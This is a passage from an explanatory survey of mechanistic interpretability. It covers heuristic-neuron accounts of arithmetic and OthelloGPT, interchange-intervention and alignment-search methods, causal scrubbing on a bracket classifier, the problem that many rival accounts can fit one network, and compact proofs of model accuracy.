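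The path for the rough size resembles the range rules, and the path for the last digit resembles both the digit rules and the circle with T = 10. Claude's graphs use transcoder features instead of neurons, so the similarity is between descriptions and doesn't establish that Claude and Llama share a mechanism.

### Local rules in a board game

Researchers have proposed a bag of heuristics for the board game Othello as well as for arithmetic. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on sequences of Othello moves to predict which moves are legal next. In Othello, a player who places a disc captures any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between that disc and another of their own. To predict legal moves, the network has to keep track of who owns each square, and researchers can read this ownership from its internal activity.

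*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each for a small area. For example, one rule might be that a square changes hands when a player moves on one side of it and already owns the square on the other side. The estimate of the board goes up and down repeatedly from layer to layer, as it would if rules kept adding to it and correcting each other. The post presents this as a best guess and does not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules.

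A commenter on the post argues that a bag of rules may be close to the best that this architecture can do. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can follow a line of discs for only a limited number of steps, but it can check many local patterns at once. If the commenter is right, a long list of rules would be the correct account of the network, even if it looks untidy.

Nikankin and colleagues think heuristics could be enough to predict every legal move on an Othello board, but that no set of heuristics is likely to cover all of arithmetic.

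### Whose rules are they?

People identified the five families by looking at plots of neuron activity, which Nikankin and colleagues name as a limitation of their work. The ablations partly address this, because labels unrelated to the neurons would not have helped find the ones that matter. But the ablations don't show that these labels are the best ones. For example, the neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 fits both a range rule and a digit rule.

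A label can also be too broad. The ten numbers that the "multiple of 8" neuron favours most are all multiples of 16: 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608 and 768.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, test neuron labels without relying on anyone's judgement of a plot. They gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and labelled the neurons separately in each format with the same 60% threshold. If a label describes what a neuron does in general, it should not change with the format.

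Many of the important neurons were the same in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, though, only 30.6% of these shared neurons had exactly the same rule families in every format, averaged over the four operations. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. But partial agreement was common, and the families assigned in any two formats had an average overlap of 0.75, where 1 means identical. A neuron's full set of families in one format is therefore a fairly poor guide to its set in another, but the two sets usually share some families.

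For problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, the researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. But these neurons are in the later layers, where the successful run already contains the answer, so copying their activity may just transfer the answer. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the neurons follow the same rules in both formats.

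The format also affects accuracy. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of the multiplications written as symbols, 97% of those in code and 65% of the word problems. A list of rules about numbers doesn't explain these differences.

### Writing down a bag of heuristics

A sentence such as "the model combines many partial rules" is accurate but can't be used to predict the model's answer to a particular problem. A role diagram with 3,200 labelled neurons would be unreadable, and grouping them into five families would hide the details that determine whether the model answers 158 or 168.

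A program looks more promising, and the main part is short:

```
for each rule r that the problem satisfies:
    for each number c that r favours:
        score[c] = score[c] + weight[r][c]
return the c with the highest score
```

Nearly all the program's content is in the table of rules and weights, which needs thousands of rows for subtraction alone. The first line also makes the rules unnecessary, because the program has to subtract 68 from 226 to decide whether 226 − 68 satisfies "the result lies between 150 and 180". To explain the network, a program would have to state each condition in terms of the neuron's inputs, such as each number's position on the helix.

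Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted neurons come closest to such a table. Each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable numbers, so the 4,587 neurons need about 124,000. That is far fewer than GPT-J's roughly 6 billion parameters, but far too many for anyone to work through by hand. Researchers have also failed to find short programs for some much smaller networks.

A researcher could test a weighted table by replacing each neuron's real activity with the value given by its rule, running the model on all 45,451 subtractions, and counting how often its answers match the original model's, including the wrong ones. The ablations in Llama3-8B didn't test this, because they removed neurons without substituting the rules' values. A causal model that uses different variables for different inputs could be tested in a similar way, and might need fewer cases if large groups of problems depend on the same few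 rules.

When a full table is impractical, a statistical summary is less misleading. It could give the share of neurons in each family, the average effect of removing them and the usual size of the model's errors. A reader could use it to predict that removing the neurons for even numbers will hurt problems with even numbers most, or that a wrong sum from GPT-J will probably be off by 10. The reader could not use it to predict whether the model will get 226 − 68 right.

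## Interchange experiments: causal models put to the test

An interchange intervention, like the swap in the induction circuit, is a stricter test of an account than an ablation. The account has to predict the exact answer the network will give, not just which problems the network will do worse on when a researcher removes some neurons. An account can predict the exact answer only if it has named variables and functions that compute them, so these experiments use causal models.

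### Swapping one variable

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a function that computes each variable from the others. A researcher intervenes on a variable by fixing its value and recomputing everything that depends on it. By this definition, a neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every neuron. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when a small causal model is a faithful simplification of a large one rather than a "just-so" story about it.

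Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. Here are two causal models of how it might do so:

```
Model 1:   P = X + Y     output = P + Z
Model 2:   P = Y + Z     output = X + P
```

They agree on every ordinary sum, so no test of inputs and outputs can separate them. An interchange intervention can:

1. Choose a base input, such as (2, 3, 4), and a source input, such as (5, 1, 8). Their sums are 9 and 14.
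2. Run the causal model on the source and record P.
3. Run it on the base, but give P the recorded value.
4. Make the same swap in the network, using the activity that corresponds to P.
5. Compare the two outputs.

In Model 1, P is 5 + 1 = 6 on the source, so the output after the swap is 6 + 4 = 10. In Model 2, P is 1 + 8 = 9, so the output is 2 + 9 = 11. Neither 10 nor 11 is the sum of the base or of the source, so an output of 10 is fairly specific evidence for Model 1.

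Step 4 needs an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and specifies how to read the variable's value from the activity there. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) then measures how often the causal model and the network agree over a set D of base and source pairs:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ N(b, P ← s) = M(b, P ← s) ]

Here N is the network, M is the causal model, and "b, P ← s" means a run on base b with the value of P taken from source s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the outputs are equal in 80 of 100 swaps, IIA is 80%.

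Wrong causal models can score above zero. For numbers from 1 to 10, Models 1 and 2 give the same output on about 7% of all possible swaps, those where X and Z change by the same amount. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means every swap has the same effect in the causal model and the network. However, more than one causal model can get a perfect score on the same network.

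### Finding a variable that is spread across neurons

A low IIA may mean that the causal model is wrong, but it may also mean that the researcher looked for P in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two neurons that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1:

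```
h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
answer "true" if h1 + h2 > 1.8
```

The obvious causal model has one variable for each input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable should turn "false" into "true". If the researcher aligns that variable with h1 and swaps h1, the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

The causal model is correct, but each neuron mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, so rotating (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees recovers the inputs. Swapping the recovered x₁ and rotating forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. These add up to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

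In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activity vectors.
2. Copy a chosen block of coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare its output with the causal model's output after the same swap.
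5. Adjust the rotation slightly to make agreement more likely, and repeat with other pairs.

This training changes only the rotation, while the network and the causal model stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in transformed coordinates, some of which are left for activity that plays no role in the behaviour.

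Geiger and colleagues tried this method on a small network that receives four objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are both true, while A, B, C, C is false. A causal model with one variable per pair, recording whether that pair matches, reached 100% IIA in the first layer. The best alignment from a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. A causal model that stores only the first object also solves the task, but its IIA stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. These scores come from the same swaps used to train the rotations, so they don't measure how well the alignments hold on new swaps.

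A label can be misleading even when its variable gets a perfect score. In a second experiment, the researchers studied BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, talking to someone "in a taxi" implies talking to someone "in a car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second reached 100% IIA. They then searched inside the aligned block for a smaller one that held only the identity of the first word, and found one with an IIA of up to 98%. The aligned block therefore seems to store the two words, not the relation between them. Copying both words to another sentence also copies their relation, so the original test could not distinguish these possibilities. The same check on the network that compares pairs found no trace of the first object's identity, which supports the label "do these match?"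 for that network.

### GPT-2 small adds three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method to follow a sum through the layers. They trained GPT-2 small further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, which makes 1,000 possible inputs. They then tested seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable P. Every model makes a different prediction for the swap described earlier, from (5, 1, 8) into (2, 3, 4):

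| P | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| X | 12 |
| Y | 7 |
| Z | 13 |
| X + Y | 10 |
| Y + Z | 11 |
| X + Z | 16 |
| X + Y + Z | 14 |

The researchers searched for P in the residual stream at each of the 12 layers, across all the tokens of the prompt. They tried 64, 128 and 256 dimensions for P and got similar results.

Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could locate X, Y and Z separately, so the network was still holding the three numbers. At layer 11, only the model with the full sum fitted. Between these layers, the fit of the other six models declined gradually. Among the three models with a sum of two numbers, X + Y fitted best. They think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

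The full-sum model had perfect IIA at every layer, including layers where the numbers were still separate. The BERT experiment had the same problem. Copying all three numbers from the source makes the network output the source's sum, whether or not it has added them yet. The evidence that the network has finished adding by layer 11 is therefore that the other six models fail there, since the full-sum model would succeed either way.

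The partial fits in the middle layers are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an account with 70% IIA is mostly right or could be completely misleading. The average alone isn't enough to tell, because the network might match the account exactly on most inputs and not at all on the rest, or match it loosely on all of them.

### Different causal models for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues address this by letting the causal model vary with the input. A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and uses different intermediate variables for each. For example, it might compute X + Y first when X is small and Y + Z first when X is larger. For inputs that no detailed model fits, it uses the full-sum model, which does not specify any intermediate steps.

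Assigning every input to the full-sum model guarantees perfect IIA but explains nothing, while using X + Y for every input makes a strong claim that often fails. The researchers therefore measured a combined model's strength, the share of inputs it assigns to a detailed model, at a required level of IIA.

To form the groups, they tested every pair of inputs with each causal model, swapping in both directions. A pair scored 1 if both swaps worked, 0.5 if one did and 0 if neither did. For each causal model, they ranked the inputs by how well their swaps worked and added them to a group in that order as long as the group's average score stayed above the required level. They kept the largest group, removed its inputs, and repeated the process with the rest.

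At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than their individual members when the required IIA was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%.

The results were clearer on a second task, in which GPT-2 small learned to evaluate 64 logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". The model could evaluate the part in parentheses first, or use De Morgan's laws to rewrite the formula as "X or not Y". At layer 10, with perfect IIA required, one combination of variables covered 75% of the formulas and another covered 88%, while each variable alone covered at most about half.

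Some of this gain comes from the procedure, which starts with the causal model that covers the most inputs and then adds others, so a combination will nearly always cover at least as much as its best member. The procedure also scores the groups on the same swaps it used to form them. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its existence, and scoring the groups on other swaps would be a better test.

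The procedure also gives a list of inputs for each group rather than a rule like "when X is small". With 64 formulas, a reader can look each one up, but to predict what the network does with an unlisted input, someone would still have to find out what the inputs in a group have in common.

### Comparing prices in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a fixed alignment on new inputs. The paper studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA language model, trained to follow instructions. A typical prompt contained an instruction to say yes only if something costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by an amount. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly.

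The researchers wrote four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. To find the variables, they extended distributed alignment search so that it also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Successful alignments used only 5% to 10% of the dimensions for each variable.

| Causal model | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | is the amount above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
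| Both boundaries | is it above the lower limit? is it below the upper one? | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | the midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket | the two limits as a pair | 72% | about 60% |

A single swap shows how the predictions differ. Suppose the base asks about 8 dollars with limits of 2 and 6, and the source asks about 4 dollars with limits of 3 and 7. The correct answer for the base is no. If the researcher copies "below the upper limit" from the source, the both-boundaries model changes its answer to yes. Copying the source's midpoint or limits leaves the answer at no, because 8 dollars is still above the upper limit.

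The two boundary models scored far higher than the others. The one-variable model scored slightly higher than the two-variable model, but it specifies less of the computation because it leaves the comparison with the upper limit to the final step. Wu and colleagues suggest that aligning two variables at once is harder.

They then kept the learned rotation and changed the prompts:

| Test | Causal model | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
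|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | both boundaries | 85% | 86% |
| Limits of 2.51 and 5.51, after training on 5.49 and 8.49 | left boundary | 95% | 95% |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | both boundaries | 84% | 83% |
| "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no" | both boundaries | 84% | 83% |

The last row is good evidence that the alignment found something about prices, because a block of activity that merely pushed Alpaca towards the word "yes" would be of little use when the answer had to be "True". However, transfer got worse in the top three layers at the final position, where Alpaca is probably already combining the result with the output word.

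Transfer tests also helped expose a false alignment. The researchers ran the same search on a LLaMA network with random weights, which couldn't do the task, and reached an IIA of up to 69%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The alignment's IIA fell to 0% on every transfer test.

Both boundary models always give the right answer, so neither can predict which 15% of prompts Alpaca will get wrong. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the both-boundaries model's IIA was 71%, compared with 88% on prompts Alpaca got right. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right output. If so, a causal model that included the cause of these near misses could in principle reach a higher IIA than one that is always correct.

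### Causal scrubbing: swaps that should change nothing

An interchange intervention usually changes the output, and the causal model predicts the new output. In causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research also used on the induction circuit, the swap should preserve the behaviour. Geiger and colleagues include both methods in the theory of causal abstraction.

Researchers used causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and is right on 99.99% of random strings. They had already written a prose account of how it works. The network reads the string from right to left and keeps track of a height, which rises by one at each closing bracket and falls by one at each opening bracket. It then makes two checks:

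- **Count test:** the height is zero at the end.
- **Horizon test:** the height never falls below zero.

According to the account, heads 1.0 and 2.0 deliver the result of the count test to the output, and head 2.1 delivers the result of the horizon test. (Internally, the network tracks the proportion of opening brackets, which contains the same information as the height.)

To make this formal, the researchers had to state which inputs each head should treat alike. If head 2.1 delivers only the result of the horizon test, its output on one string can replace its output on any other string with the same result. Three strings are enough for an example:

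| String | Count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|
| `(())` | pass | pass |
| `)(` | pass | fail |
| `()))` | fail | pass |

Suppose the network is classifying `(())`. The tester can replace the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with their outputs on `)(`, replace head 2.1's output with its output on `()))`, and take everything else that feeds directly into the answer from a random string. The account predicts that the network will still output "balanced", even though `)(` and `()))` are both unbalanced.

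The researchers made such swaps for 2,000 randomly chosen cases at a time and calculated how much of the network's performance survived:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss after swaps − normal loss) / loss with shuffled outputs

The normal loss was 0.0003, and shuffling the network's outputs among the strings raised it to 4.30. So a loss of 0.52 after the swaps means that 88% of that difference was recovered.

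| Claim | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 deliver the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but the count test also requires an opening bracket at the start | 0.30 | 93% |
| The 93% claim, plus how head 0.0 supplies the count test | 0.55 | 88% |
| The 93% claim, plus a separate horizon test at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, corrected for where head 0.0 really attends | 0.68 | 84% |
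| Detailed claims about both tests together | 1.22 | 72% |

The broad claims did well, but the full detailed account did noticeably worse. When the test included all the details, the network classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 61% for shuffled outputs.

Testing a formal version of the explanation also improved the prose version. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat any string that starts with a closing bracket as unbalanced, even if it passes the plain count test. The swap from `)(` above should therefore not have been allowed, and excluding such swaps raised the score from 88% to 93%. But the researchers note that the first score alone gave them no clear reason to look for a mistake. An account that names the wrong feature can still score well if that feature usually agrees with the right one.

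A high score can also be weak evidence for the claim being tested. The researchers recovered 88% when they tested the claim about head 0.0, but they still recovered 84% when they replaced that head's output with its output on a random string. Only the difference of four percentage points is evidence that the head supplies the count test.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. To test the horizon claim at each position, the researchers sampled up to 40 separate replacements for one string. Head 2.1 reacts to a failure at any position, so one bad replacement can make it reject a balanced string, even if the account is right about nearly all the others.

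### Swaps that use a dormant route

As with the Dallas swaps in Claude, a successful swap may not show what the network uses in an ordinary run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how distributed alignment search can go wrong in this way.

Suppose a layer's activity has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second can change the output, but in ordinary runs it is always 0. So neither coordinate carries information from the input to the output. Let the base activity be (−1, 0) and the source activity (1, 0). Patching along a direction v of length 1 gives:

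patched = base + (v·source − v·base) × v

| Direction v | Patched activity | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, no change |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0, no change |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1, the output changes |

Swapping along the diagonal direction reads the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate and writes part of it into the second, which creates a connection that the network did not have. A search that maximises IIA will favour such a direction because swapping along it has the effect that the causal model predicts.

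Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of a name, although earlier analysis had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They found a similar effect with facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. They think this effect explains why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

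They don't reject the method. In the same name task, they found another direction for the position information and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They also argue that the residual stream, where Pîslar and colleagues searched, is less prone to the problem than the inside of an MLP.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, showing that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

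A dormant layer might contain two routes that both carry the information and normally cancel out, in which case patching only one of them would reveal a real route. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because their results suggest that misleading directions exist in every MLP layer between two parts that exchange a feature. The disagreement over definitions doesn't affect the two-coordinate example, where the swap succeeds even though the network never uses that route on its own. Patching each coordinate separately would expose the problem there.

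### Alignments that do the work themselves

Distributed alignment search is limited to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated alignments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can align any network perfectly with any algorithm.

Two of the assumptions suggest why. One is that different inputs produce different activity, so the activity is always enough to identify the input. The other is that for every output, some possible activity produces it. A flexible enough alignment can then identify the input from the activity, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and set new activity that makes the network give the required answer. IIA would be perfect, but the alignment would have performed the computation attributed to the network.

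Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. With flexible alignments, they reached 100% IIA on the name task in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. They got similar results with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either. When they repeated the experiment on pairs of matching objects, the first layer was no longer clearly the easiest to align, and networks with random weights scored over 80%.

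Restricting alignments to rotations avoids this result, but researchers could then miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store variables this way. For pretrained large language models, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a causal variable that needs a non-linear alignment. Some networks represent numbers on circles, but a rotation can isolate the plane containing each circle, so a non-linear alignment is not needed.

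The restriction looks reasonable for language models so far, but it isn't a complete safeguard. The rotation in the Alpaca study has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and a search of this size can find accidental structure, as it did in the random LLaMA network. In their earlier experiment on matching pairs, Geiger and colleagues also found that IIA on a random network rose when they made its hidden layer far larger than its input. A high score is therefore stronger evidence for the causal model if the same search fails on a random network and the alignment still works on new prompts.

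The complexity of the alignment may be useful evidence. In the Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues found that perfect IIA on the name task required simpler alignments as training went on, as one would expect if the network was gradually taking over computation from the alignment. But they see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a higher IIA justifies.

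## Theory: rival accounts of one network, and explanations turned into proofs

With no limit on alignments, researchers can match any algorithm to any network. Even under strict limits, several accounts of one network may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an account is identifiable if no rival passes the same tests.

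### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival accounts by trying every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can build this from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as:

```
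Algorithm 1:   P = x or y         Q = x and y        output = P and not Q
Algorithm 2:   P = x and not y    Q = y and not x    output = P or Q
```

Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then listed the ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, requiring each reading to follow from the readings of the neurons before it. For example, a neuron whose activity is x + y takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It can be read as "x or y" if both 1 and 2 count as true, or as "x and y" if only 2 does. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across the 85 circuits.

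Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Using this approach, the team tried only two algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one account in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% did in the algorithm-first search. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer accounts, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

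These numbers may overstate the problem in practice. Apart from added noise, the networks have only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to expose a wrong account. Two accounts also counted as rivals if they placed the same algorithm in different neurons. But the problem remained in a richer task. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 circuits that passed.

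Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't guarantee a unique account, even when researchers prefer the simplest one. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring researchers to give a causal reason for every part of the network they leave out.

### Does an account have to be unique?

An account can be useful without being unique. Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs can use any account that predicts them well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes one such pragmatic position, which Neel Nanda and others put forward in 2025. They propose choosing test tasks where success would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal.

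Uniqueness matters more for other uses. If a network has a spare circuit for a task, an account of one circuit can predict the output, but removing that circuit won't disable the behaviour because the other still works. Uniqueness also matters to anyone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm and wants to know which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that they need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

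*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst has to make and traces their effect on a regulatory statement. An analyst free to make these choices could make an explanation look more stable than it is.

### Comparing networks without writing an account

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that one circuit can have many accounts. They ask whether two networks share an account, even if nobody has written it down. They define two accounts as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To measure approximate equivalence, they find the distance from each network that fits one account to the nearest network that fits the other, and take the largest of these distances.

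A vague account fits a wide range of networks. At the extreme, "the network somehow gets the right answer" fits every network that does. Sun and Toneva prove a limit on how much the accounts of two networks can differ when the networks have similar internal activity. This limit loosens as the accounts fit a wider range of networks, so similar activity is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when the accounts are vague.

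Nobody can list every network that fits an account, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit. These parts shouldn't affect the behaviour, so the variants should share the original's account.
2. Check whether each network's activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. Two sets of activity are close if a linear transformation turns one into the other with little error.
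3. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer. Then congruity = 1 − |2w − 1|.

If the variant is closer half the time, the two networks are indistinguishable and the score is 1. If it is closer 90% of the time, the score is 0.2.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers with known algorithms. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. They used 100 networks for each algorithm, and pairs of networks that shared an algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

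They then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier circuit analyses had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. Congruity scores matched this split, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the account to a large one. But models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could by themselves make their activity similar. The method saves the work of interpreting a circuit, but researchers must still find the circuit first to know which parts are safe to change.

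### Testing every step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out four axioms that a valid account should satisfy. The account must be a program whose steps correspond to successive stages of the network. The researcher also supplies two translations, one from the network's activity to the program's symbols and one from the symbols back to activity.

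| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the program and the network up to the same point. Their states should match after translation. |
| Component equivalence | Start one step of the program from the network's own state. The result should match the network's next state. |
| Prefix replaceability | Replace all the network's stages up to some point with the program's steps. The final output should not change. |
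| Component replaceability | Replace a single stage. The final output should not change. |

Each axiom allows failures on a small share of inputs, written ε. The two prefix tests are needed because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails on 2% of inputs, the whole program could fail on as many as 20%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. The network receives a formula such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)" and determines whether any choice of true and false values makes the formula true. The formulas had ten clauses and five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

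By their account, the first layer gathers each clause into a single position. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons evaluate the formula on the 32 possible assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active. The researchers wrote two versions of the rules for these neurons. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any assignment from a certain set makes the formula true. The detailed version uses decision trees, in which some assignments can also keep a neuron inactive.

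| Stage | Internal state differs | Output changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering clauses | less than 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Trying out values, simple rules | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Trying out values, detailed rules | 18.2% | 1.3% |

(The figures are upper confidence limits for ε.)

The simple rules describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the output slightly better. A researcher who tested only outputs would therefore choose the worse description of the network's internal steps.

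The results also depend on how neuron activity is translated into the program's state and back. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its activity was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when translating the program's state back into activity. Without this boost, replacing the stage changed the output on 13.5% of formulas under the simple rules and 24.9% under the detailed ones.

Testing the trigonometric account of modular addition raised the same issue, because its middle step produces continuous values and the test needs a rule for when two values count as equal. The account matched perfectly when values with the same effect on later steps counted as equal. When values instead counted as equal if they matched after rounding to one decimal place, ε for the middle step was 1, the worst possible value. Later researchers disputed the mechanism of this step.

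### Turning an account into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used accounts of how a network works to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. Running a small network on every input also proves such a bound, but that proof is extremely long. A good account should shorten the proof by showing that the network must treat many inputs alike. A better account should therefore allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

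"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 networks trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no MLPs. In the paper's account, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller.

The four numbers can form about 16.8 million inputs. To avoid checking them all, the researchers used the fact that an attention head averages what it attends to. For example, suppose the network is right on the sequences that keep 9 as the largest number and 3 as the last and add only 5s, and also on those that add only 2s. Then it must also be right on 5, 9, 2, 3, which mixes the two. So the researchers needed to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

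Shorter proofs use more of the account, such as the claim that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The account is never exact, so the proof has to assume that whatever the account leaves out causes as much error as possible.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
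| Full account | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Full account, with cruder limits on errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees were also higher for networks that fitted the account more closely, even among proofs of similar length. This supports using guarantees to judge accounts. But the last two rows use the same account, so half of the guarantee depends on how cleverly the researchers handled the errors.

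Wu and colleagues, who had combined the matrix and coset accounts of permutation networks, applied this test to the accounts. They tried to build an idealised network from each account, then calculated the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Suppose the idealised network's logit for the right answer is 5 higher than its next-highest logit. If the real network's margin can differ from this by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If it could differ by 6, the proof can't count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right.

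They tested 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of permutations | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it doesn't explain how the neurons multiply the matrices.

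The average was 50.4% because the combined account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where the proofs failed didn't fit the account. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Among the 55% of networks without such a mismatch, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs exposed a gap in the account that measuring accuracy alone would have missed, since all the networks answered almost perfectly.

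A failed proof is only weak evidence against an account, because the researchers may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. The coset account does describe individual neurons correctly. But the evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared. Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions, such as reversing the signs of neurons' inputs, on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results still pointed towards that account.

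### Why the proofs don't reach large models

Small errors are the main obstacle. In the networks that find the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The researchers could simplify the final product with little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately, the proof had to allow for the worst case, in which the errors reinforce each other. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

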